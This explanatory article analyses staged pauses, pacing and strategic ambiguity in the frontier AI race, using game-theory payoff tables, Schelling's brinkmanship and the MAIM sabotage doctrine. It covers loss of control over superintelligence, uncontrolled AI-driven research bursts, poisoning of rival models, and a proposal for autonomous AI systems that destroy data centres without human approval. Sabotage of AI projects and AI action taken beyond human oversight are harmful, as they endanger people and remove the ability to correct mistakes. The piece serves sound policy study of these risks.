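# Staged pauses and strategic unpredictability in frontier AI development and regulation

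## What is being paused, by whom, and what is kept uncertain

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it would put off training its next model from November to January. The journalist Barkha Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company has not met its safety goals by then.

A staged pause is a temporary halt with a date or condition for ending or reviewing it. Companies, governments and suppliers of computing power can all impose one. They can also practise strategic unpredictability, which means deliberately keeping others uncertain about one's next move in order to influence what they do. Both tactics are much older than AI. They matter for frontier models (AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far) because several rivals are building such models at once, and because many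 of the people in charge think a badly built one could cause a disaster for everybody. The question is whether the two tactics make a disaster less likely than steady rules announced in advance, such as a fixed set of tests before any release.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the word "pause". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asks instead for pacing, which means developing no faster than safety work can keep up with, without halting training altogether. The opposite is racing, which means developing as fast as possible whatever the risk. Even *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced the delay, describes stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. The delay is nonetheless a small staged pause.

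### Who can halt what

A developer can pause a model's training, internal use or release. Anthropic's delay applies to training. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

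The choice among these matters because they reduce different risks. Holding back a release keeps a model away from members of the public who might misuse it, but does little about dangers inside the company, such as theft of the model or its use in building a more capable successor. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count delayed releases as pacing, because capabilities keep growing at the same rate out of public view. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports a similar view from Elon Musk, who also runs an AI developer. Responding to Amodei's first essay, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A training pause does slow the growth of capability, but existing models keep running, with whatever risk they already carry.

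Governments work mostly through law. A legislature can postpone the date a law takes effect, a regulator can hold off enforcing an existing law, and a trade ministry can stop issuing export licences. Freezing licences holds developers back, while postponing a safety law lets them go faster. Governments can also intervene directly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, on national security grounds that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Amodei's proposed legislation would go further and let regulators block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

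Compute providers, the companies that make AI chips or rent out computing power over the internet, can also hold back deliveries or close a developer's account, and a developer without computing power has to stop. A provider may do this for its own reasons or because a government has told it to, and the customer cannot always tell which.

### Capabilities, aims and responses

"Uncertainty" here covers at least three things a rival may not know: how capable an actor's systems are, what the actor wants, and how it will respond to the rival's next move.

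Capability is the easiest to hide, because outsiders see only what a company releases and cannot observe even a training pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, by the software commentator behind Tech Trenches, complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Such secrecy probably favours racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could leave states unsure of the balance of power and afraid that rivals will overtake them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, finds that pacing is harder to sustain when firms' internal capabilities stay hidden for a time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, however, conjectures that states would have more room for a stable pause if they were less sure who is ahead. This is in line with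 an older model in which knowing too much about a rival's progress tempts developers to skimp on safety.

Two developers with the same models and budgets may have different aims. Given a safe chance to stop, one would take it, while the other would keep racing whatever anyone else did. The second is a never-stop type, and a developer that only looks like one will provoke the same reactions. Deterrence depends on intentions, although military planners traditionally focus on an enemy's capabilities instead, as the economist Thomas Schelling remarked in *Arms and Influence*, his 1966 book on coercion.

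Someone who knows a rival's capabilities and aims may still be unable to predict its responses. In the 1950s President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States might or might not respond to a Chinese attack on the island of Quemoy, depending on whether it looked like the start of an assault on Formosa (Taiwan). Schelling gives this as a case of purposeful ambiguity in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*.

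Resolving one of these uncertainties does not necessarily resolve the others. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work within each frontier company, with employee-like access, to check that it keeps its safety commitments. Such evaluators could report that a training run had stopped, but not what the board would decide if a competitor later pulled ahead.

### Three basic games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, here two developers or two states, and each picks a strategy, here to stop or to race. Each combination of strategies gives each player a payoff, a number that is higher the more the player likes the result. In an equilibrium, no player can raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy, though the result may not be good for any of them.

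In the next three tables, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is its worst. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B stops (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, though both would get 3 if both stopped. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, and talking does not help, because each player would break an agreement to stop even if certain that the other would honour it.

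Stag hunt:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Here, both players do best if both stop. Each wants to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races, so there are two equilibria, one where both stop and one where both race. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

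Chicken:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The game of Chicken is named after two drivers who head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A collision is the worst outcome for both. If neither player chooses at random, one races and the other gives way in equilibrium, and each wants to be the one that races.

Suppose A convinces B that it will never stop. In chicken this helps A, because B's best reply is to give way. In the stag hunt it leaves both worse off, because B would have stopped alongside A but now races. In the prisoner's dilemma it changes nothing, because B was going to race anyway. Whether a reputation for recklessness is useful therefore depends on which game the players are in.

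### How the cost of disaster changes the game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, sets out a simple model in which the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only while the expected harm from disaster is low. People often treat the race as one in public debate.

Two sides can each try to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. If neither builds it, both get 0. The winner of a race gains 10 and the loser loses 10, and if both race they have equal chances. But there is a 10% chance that the winner loses control of what it has built, and then both sides suffer the same disaster. (Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.) If the disaster costs 50, a side that races alone can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If it costs 200, the same side can expect 9 − 20 = −11. The other outcomes follow in the same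 way:

| What happens | One side's payoff if disaster costs 50 | One side's payoff if disaster costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival stops | 4 | −11 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 |
| It stops, the rival races | −14 | −29 |

If a disaster means a loss of 50, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing against a rival that has stopped is better than stopping too (4 against 0). If the loss is 200, it is a stag hunt. The game changes from one to the other at a loss of 90, nine times the value of winning. In general, with a prize W, a loss C from disaster and a probability q of disaster, the game becomes a stag hunt once q is greater than W/(W + C).

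The formula puts the threshold for mutual restraint at 50% or higher only if doom is no worse than winning is good. This answers a common objection, made by Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the essay, that mutual restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

Ash had a better point about secrecy: if the other side builds a superintelligence in secret and it works, there is no way to retaliate. That fear makes stopping riskier, though it does not turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If a disaster is valued at −200, stopping is the better choice only when the rival is more than 45% likely to stop too. If losing the race is three times as bad, at −30, that figure rises to 62%. With a disaster valued at −100, just past the threshold, it is 90% even with the original penalty for losing. Two sides can therefore both prefer a joint stop and still race because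 neither is confident enough that the other will stop. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*.

A and B may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. If A puts the harm at 200 and B puts it at 50, B will race whatever A does. Once A realises this, it does best to race too, because its payoff is −20 if it races and −29 if it does not. A's fear of disaster can therefore prevent a race only if B shares it.

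The model's weakest assumption is that one racer creates as much danger as two. Suppose instead that the chance of disaster is 5% with one racer and 30% with two, because a close contest leads both to cut corners, and that disaster has a payoff of −100. Racing alone is then worth 4.5, stopping while the rival races −14.5, and racing together −30, which makes this a game of chicken. Roussel and colleagues, who let a paused state keep some chance of winning, find that if disaster is bad enough, both sides stop whatever the other does. The choice to stop therefore depends a good deal on how one thinks the danger arises, and the people making these decisions disagree about that.

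### Threats and promises

A player who makes a threat says they will do harm if another player does the wrong thing. A player who makes a promise says they will do something welcome, or hold back from harm, if the other player does the right thing. If the other player complies, the first player must keep a promise but does not have to carry out a threat.

Coercion needs both a threat and an assurance. Schelling's example is "One more step and I shoot", which can stop a man only if he believes that he will not be shot if he stands still. An enemy who expects an attack anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner. Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, that the pain must seem to depend on the victim's own behaviour. In an AI race, the matching assurance is a credible promise that others will answer restraint with restraint and not exploit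 it.

Schelling also separated deterrence, a threat meant to keep someone from starting something, from compellence, a threat meant to make someone act. A driver who parks across a road deters others, since any collision is then up to whoever comes along, while a driver who wants the parked car gone has to drive at it. Compellence is usually harder. It needs a deadline, it leaves open how much compliance is enough, and the side that gives way is seen to do so. The punishment often has to begin before the other side believes in it, so the punisher must be able to bear it for as long as it takes. Withholding supplies meets that condition well. In June 1945, when French forces were occupying a border area of northern Italy against Allied wishes, President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley, and the threat worked.

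A government that threatens to cut off chips to any developer that starts a training run above a certain size is trying to deter. Cutting off chips to a developer whose run is already under way, until the run ends, is much closer to compellence, which is harder. Most demands that a rival pause are of this second kind, because the leading developers are already building frontier models. Vagueness can occasionally help, because a government can quietly meet an imprecise demand without seeming to submit. Schelling allowed that one might also keep an enemy guessing to leave him anxious or unprepared. But vagueness more often hurts, because an enemy who does not know what would satisfy the other side cannot comply.

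In a conditional pause, a company promises to stay stopped if its rivals stop and threatens to resume if they do not. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends such pauses but doubts that they are easier to get than unconditional ones. To keep its word, a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really pausing too, and Irving thinks companies seldom act on such evidence.

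## How brinkmanship works, and threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A threat to race if the other side races is easy to believe in a stag hunt, where racing is the best reply to racing, but not in chicken, where the best reply is to give way and both players know it. Nuclear powers face the same problem on a larger scale. No American president could plausibly promise to start a war that would destroy American cities in order to keep Soviet troops out of West Berlin.

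Nobody can credibly threaten certain mutual ruin, so in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980) Schelling proposed the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which one side credibly starts a process that might end in mutual ruin. In his example, two people are in a rowing boat, and one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows. The other will not believe this threat. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, both are already in danger, and the person rocking it only has to continue, without ever deciding to capsize it.

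Brinkmanship is pressing a rival by raising the chance of a disaster that would hurt both sides. Schelling thought of the brink as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, not as a cliff edge with safe ground right up to it. In *Arms and Influence*, he described the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a contest in taking risks. The American blockade would have made no sense if it led inevitably to nuclear war or involved no danger. He reasoned similarly about trip wires, such as a small garrison whose defeat might draw in a larger army. Asking simply whether a trip wire works is, he wrote, "mistaking two simple extremes for a more complicated range of probabilities".

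### How much risk makes the target yield

Suppose the target of a threat assigns a value of 10 to standing firm without a disaster, 4 to yielding and −90 to a disaster. If standing firm carries a probability r of disaster, its expected value is 10(1 − r) − 90r = 10 − 100r. This equals the value of yielding when r is 0.06, so the target yields once the risk exceeds 6%.

In general, if F is the value of standing firm without a disaster, Y the value of yielding and D the value of disaster, the threshold is (F − Y)/(F − D). It is low here because the target has only 6 points to gain by holding out and 100 to lose. A target that expects its rival to dominate it after it yields will hold out for much longer, while a worse disaster makes it yield sooner:

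| | Disaster worth −90 | Disaster worth −990 |
|---|---|---|
| **Yielding worth 4** | 6% | 0.6% |
| **Yielding worth −20** | 30% | 3% |

The bottom row shows one reason assurance matters. A threatener who can convince the target that it will lose little by yielding can get the same result with a fifth of the risk.

### When the threat is worth making

The threatener would also suffer in a disaster. Suppose it values a met demand at 10, a dropped or unresolved demand at 4 and a disaster at −90. If it makes no threat, it gets 4. An ordinary target yields when the risk of disaster reaches 6%, but a never-stop type never yields. Let p be the chance that the target is a never-stop type.

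A threat that carries a 6% risk is worth 0.94 × 4 − 0.06 × 90 = −1.64 against a never-stop type. Averaged over both types of target, it is worth 10(1 − p) − 1.64p, which is more than 4 only if p is below about 52%. If the risk is 20%, the threat's value against a never-stop type falls to 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 90 = −14.8, and its average value is more than 4 only if p is below about 24%.

A threatener might still go to 20%, because it does not know the target's exact threshold and a higher risk will sway targets that a lower one would not. But a higher risk also makes it worse to be wrong about targets that will never yield. The calculation also assumes that the danger ends as soon as the target yields, which is roughly true of a blockade, since a navy can lift it, but may not be true of AI.

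### Resolve and private information

A side's resolve is the greatest risk it will run before giving way. If both sides knew each other's resolve, the less resolute side would give way at once and nobody would run any risk. Brinkmanship is dangerous because each side knows only its own resolve and learns about its rival's by watching how long the rival holds out.

The economist Barry Nalebuff modelled such a contest in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986) and found what he called the neutrality of escalation. Making each step more dangerous ends the crisis sooner but does not change the total risk the two sides run, because they take fewer steps. For instance, a state willing to run a total risk of 6% can hold out for about three months if the danger is 2% a month, but for only about six weeks if it is 4%.

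In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), the political scientist Robert Powell models a crisis in which neither side knows exactly how much risk the other would accept. The more resolute side does not always win. If A would run a risk of up to 12% and B only 8%, but A believes that B would probably go to 20%, A may well give way first. A side can therefore benefit from looking more resolute than it is. Richard Nixon's "madman" strategy of seeming too irrational to back down is an extreme attempt at this.

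In earlier models of brinkmanship, the outcome depends almost entirely on each state's willingness to run risks, not its strength. In Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), a state also chooses how much force to use. More force makes it more likely to prevail in a limited war but also raises the risk that the war gets out of control. An AI developer faces a similar choice about how fast to go, since speed improves its chances of winning but adds to the danger.

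### What changes when the danger comes from AI

Kennedy created a danger in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. An AI developer usually creates danger as a by-product of racing, which it wants to do anyway. A rival watching it race cannot tell whether it is making a demand, let alone what would satisfy it. A coercive threat also needs assurance that the danger will end if the target complies. Here there is little reason to expect the developer to stop racing even if the rival stops, because in a game of chicken, each side does best by racing alone.

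Nobody can measure the danger or get others to agree on it. The target responds to the risk it perceives, so if it perceives only a third of the true risk, the threatener has to create an 18% risk for the target to see 6%. At 18%, the threat is worth making only if the chance of facing a target that will never stop, whatever the risk, is below about 26%. Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have put a figure on the odds of war, but both had a fair idea of what a nuclear war would be like. AI developers and governments, by contrast, disagree about whether there is a serious risk at all.

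The danger may remain after the target stops, because stolen copies of existing models may be impossible to recover and the threatener may continue its own project. If half the risk remains after the target yields, then with the same payoffs as before, yielding is worth 4 − 47r instead of 4, and the target's threshold rises from 6% to about 11%. But at 11%, the threatener still faces a risk of nearly 6% when the target yields, so a met demand is worth only about 4.3 to it. The threat is then worth making only if the chance of a never-stop type is below about 3%. If stopping removes none of the risk, the target will not yield at any level of risk short of certain disaster.

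Reckless racing is therefore a poor way to coerce a rival. Threatening to attack the rival's AI project avoids some of these difficulties, because the shared danger is then war between states, which governments have more experience judging, and the state making the threat can call off the attack.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was head of the data company Scale AI at the time.

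They start from the premise that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. If the rival keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. They expect each major power to disable projects it finds threatening rather than wait for either outcome. They think this is already the default situation, whether or not anybody adopts it as a policy, and they recommend making it orderly.

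Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project form an escalation ladder, in which each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next. A state worried about a rival's project might start with warnings and spying, then move to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and then missile strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them. The top step is attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the poisoning of models and the destruction of chip supply chains to the list.

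*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, acknowledges that the analogy with MAD is loose. MAD works by retaliation after an attack, while MAIM works by pre-emption, which the paper compares to American efforts to set back Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. The paper also argues that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the prospect of sabotage deters either way.

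The last claim is truer of the lower rungs of the escalation ladder than of the upper ones. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. Anonymous sabotage can make a project fail, but a developer that does not know who corrupted its training run, or why, cannot tell what it would have to stop doing to avoid further sabotage. The upper rungs are closer to Schelling's rocking boat. A missile fired at a data centre in a nuclear-armed country might start a war that neither government wants, and the threat is frightening in large part because of that risk.

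### Would a determined rival be deterred?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, have pointed out a problem with pure denial, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or carries on and suffers sabotage, so it might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

Using the earlier payoffs, suppose a state gets 10 if its project survives and 4 if it stops, and that successful sabotage also leaves it with 4. If sabotage works 80% of the time, carrying on is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, which is still better than stopping. The same is true at 99%. Deterrence therefore requires some further loss, which could come from wasted investment or a risk of war. If wasted investment means that sabotage leaves the state with 2, carrying on is worth only 3.6. Alternatively, when sabotage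 works 80% of the time, a 1.3% risk of a war worth −90 is enough to deter the state, compared with 6% without sabotage. Effective sabotage does not deter by itself, but it greatly reduces the shared danger needed to make a threat work.

This is also a reason to doubt *The Jackpot Jinx*, a LessWrong critique which argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if each side expects that racing would lead to sabotage and some risk of war, and that together these would outweigh the prize. Whether they would depends on the size of the prize and how well sabotage works.

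Sabotage probably works less well than the word "malfunction" suggests. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute observes that developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if someone tampers with a model. Even Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis had also seen American and Chinese teams sabotage each other in war games about AI, and both sides' projects slowed but never stopped.

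*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a quantitative model posted online, estimates how long missile strikes would delay a country's AI development. It forecasts each country's computing power, subtracts what an attack would destroy, and calculates how much later the country would reach a given level of AI. In the model, destroying 50–90% of a country's existing computing power causes little delay, because new chips arrive so fast. Striking the few factories that make advanced chips causes a delay nearly ten times as long at its peak, but this works best early on, before most of the necessary chips are in place.

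In the model, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years, even if the attacker kept destroying new data centres as they opened. The victim could also respond by giving its leading developer nearly all the remaining computing power, which almost cancelled out the effect of a one-off strike on both data centres and factories. After a weaker strike, the leading developer could even end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

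These results come from a simulation that rests on uncertain forecasts and covers only attacks on computing power. Killing researchers or cutting electricity for long periods might cause a longer delay. Still, three years is a long time in AI, and a state might badly want that time. But an attacker would have to hit several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country to get it, and the author thinks a Chinese first strike on this scale is close to infeasible. Safety researchers in the two countries would then have to use the extra years during a war or its aftermath.

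Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. A rival set on racing might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. It would also have to spend money on defences instead of research. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions. They doubt that a state expecting sabotage would keep racing regardless of the consequences. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that sabotage will keep AI at a safe level.

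### Clear and vague red lines

A red line is a point that a rival must not cross if it wants to avoid retaliation. MAIM's proponents suggest drawing it at intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give other states time to act.

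Abecassis considers this far too late. A recursion might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. It may also have no clear start, since each new model speeds up research a little more. A state could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Moving the line back to the capabilities that make recursion possible does not help much, because any model that is good at programming is probably also good at AI research. A foreign intelligence service also has to judge a model's capabilities from a distance, when even its developers struggle to predict them and can increase them after training.

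A rival may stay well back from a vague line because it does not know exactly where the line is. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that nobody seems eager to test that threshold. They also mention that lawyers work with vague words such as "reasonable". They do not want a line as vague as "no AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which people define in many different ways), and they expect governments to clarify an ambiguous line by talking to each other. If talks fail, a small attack can show where the line was.

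The comparison with cyberattacks, however, makes vague threats look more effective than they would be against AI development. Everyone can tell when a power grid has gone down, and few governments urgently need to take down another country's grid, whereas AI progress is hard to see and every developer wants more of it. A rival that takes a small step without consequences has some reason to think the next one is safe too. Using a first attack as a signal is also risky, because the target may mistake it for the start of a larger campaign. Vagueness probably works best when everyone can see where the line is and only the response to crossing it is uncertain.

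Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor and stop than research, though this line would delay some of AI's benefits. Early attacks on chip factories also gained the most time in the strike simulation. But the earlier the line, the less evidence a government has that crossing it is dangerous, and the harder it is to believe the government would go to war over it.

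### False alarms and the pressure to strike first

A situation has crisis stability if neither side gains by striking or sprinting first. Schelling illustrated instability with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or thinks the other expects him to.

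MAIM could produce the same fear. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes a state that suspects its rival is close to superintelligence but cannot be sure. The rival may come to dominate it if it waits, but attacking may start a war over a threat that did not exist. The rival, knowing this, may expect an attack and strike first.

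Poor intelligence adds to the danger, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a strike does a state 20 units of harm (in lives, trade and the risk of a wider war), while failing to stop a rival on the verge of dominance does 90. If strikes always work, the state should attack whenever it thinks the chance of a real threat is above 20/90, or about 22%. Suppose also that the true chance is 5%, and that the state's spies raise the alarm in 90% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that the threat is real is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. The state therefore attacks, although about two in three such attacks will hit a project that was no threat. If the spies can cut false alarms to 2% of harmless cases, about 70% of alarms will be real.

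Arnold doubts that they can be nearly that accurate. Satellites and customs records reveal chips and data centres, but not better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, which had needed far less computing power than comparable American models. A country may have a dozen or more laboratories to watch, many with several sites. Spying to check a rival's progress is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods.

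Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's inspections and talks would reduce the danger. Their first point is fair, but a doctrine of sabotage makes false alarms more dangerous, because governments will have prepared attacks and have a justification ready. Their second point faces a circularity that Abecassis identifies. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to get inspections, but it needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To avoid this problem, it would have to threaten things it can already see, including ordinary data centres or targets outside AI, which is closer to blackmail than to self-defence.

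### Should AI projects be easy to attack?

MAIM's supporters and its critics at RAND give opposite advice about security. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. Large data centres are hard to bury, and security at most developers was lax when they wrote, so rivals could stop a project without going to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

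Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient instead. They draw on the Cold War, when both superpowers came to rely on missiles in submarines and hardened silos. Neither had much to gain from striking first because it could not expect to destroy all of the other's missiles at once. Their colleague Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

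The Cold War parallel is inexact. A missile in a submarine is for retaliation and can stay there unused for decades, while a well-protected AI project keeps improving. Protecting the project removes the reward for a quick attack, which is good for crisis stability, but it also makes racing safer for the racer.

Which matters more depends on whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Peter Wildeford and a co-author doubted that it would be in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, partly because the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If Wildeford is right, neither side has much reason to attack, and resilience is the safer policy because it keeps a scare from turning into a war. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, resilience would force the losing side to choose quickly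 between launching missiles and submitting.

### Kill switches held by a rival

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, contains the most elaborate revision of the idea. Its "Plan A" is a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the deal's enforcement mechanism a version of MAIM. Unlike in MAIM, the two governments agree on the sabotage in advance and deliberately make it easy to carry out.

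Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, describes how this "mutually assured compute destruction" would work. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would run only while they received encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If one side broke the deal, the other would stop sending messages and destroy the data centres. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the data centres would be in third countries so that an attack on them need not kill anyone or start a world war. This addresses much of the escalation problem in the original MAIM.

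Plan A creates other problems because it holds back software while computing power keeps growing. Davidson uses the project's own estimates that computing power will grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled burst of AI-driven AI research about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, such a burst would be 25 times faster than without Plan A, and in 2040 about 600 times faster. Progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040, which would not leave the months that Hendrycks and Khoja count on for a response.

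Davidson worries most about whether anyone would carry out the threat. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed the American data centres, it would have to expect to lose its own. To stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China would also fall further behind. Both countries keep some chips in storage, out of reach, and the United States has far more of them, so China would go from about half as much computing power as the United States to about a tenth. The same fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking each other would therefore stop the two countries from enforcing the deal.

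Schelling began with the same problem, a threat that would ruin the side carrying it out. On his reasoning, enforcement need not be certain to deter cheating. With the payoffs used earlier (10 for cheating successfully, 4 for complying and −90 for cheating and suffering destruction), a 6% chance of enforcement is enough. But a country that gets away with building superintelligence first might gain far more than 10. If the prize is worth 110, the chance of enforcement has to be at least 53%, and it may be lower than that if the enforcing government hesitates for a few days.

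Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat believable, but nobody could stop an attack launched by mistake. A system with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each month would have an 11% chance of at least one over ten years, and a single false alarm could destroy most of both economies.

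## When a developer gains by pausing during a race

A developer may have reasons to pause even if nobody threatens its data centres. If continuing puts its own future at risk, a temporary pause may benefit it despite the ground it loses to a rival. Whether it does depends mostly on what the rival does next, and the conclusions of AI race models differ largely because their assumptions about the rival differ.

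The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team in their model decides once how much care to take. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Teams take the least care when they are close together. No team can stop, see how its rivals react and start again, and a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Later models relax one or both of these restrictions.

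### Two firms that can change speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed whenever they like, from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (racing). A firm that pauses keeps the capability it already has. The safety threshold, which reflects progress in both research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet) stays level or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold.

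A firm with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns profits at a rate of exp(αA − βA′) until a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. With α = 2 and β = 1, an advance of 0.1 raises a firm's own profits by about 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. Firms discount future profits at a rate r.

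The racing strategy is to go at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are:

- If they are level and below the safety threshold, both race up to it. Once there, both develop at speed g.
- If they are level and a little above the threshold, both stop until safety catches up. If they are far above it, both race.
- If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader either races on or waits for it, whichever pays better.

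Firms pause when they are slightly too far ahead of safety but race when they are much too far ahead, because existing models stay dangerous during a pause and a firm far above the threshold would have to wait a long time, at high risk and without growing, before it was safe. A pause is therefore easiest to get early, while the danger is still small.

### When racing and pacing are stable

Suppose g = 0.5 and r = 3, and the firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5, so future profits are worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 times their current profit per unit of time. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh express this danger as an effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would give racing the same value as the actual, changing rate does. In their example it is 0.9, so racing is worth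 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345.

This race has a 33% chance of disaster within half a unit of time and an 80% chance within one unit. Racing is still worth 86% as much as pacing to the firms because they are so impatient that they value profits one unit of time away at only 5% of face value, and because they count no harm from a disaster except their own lost profits.

The theorem at the centre of the paper has two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.5 and 1.0 here:

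| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

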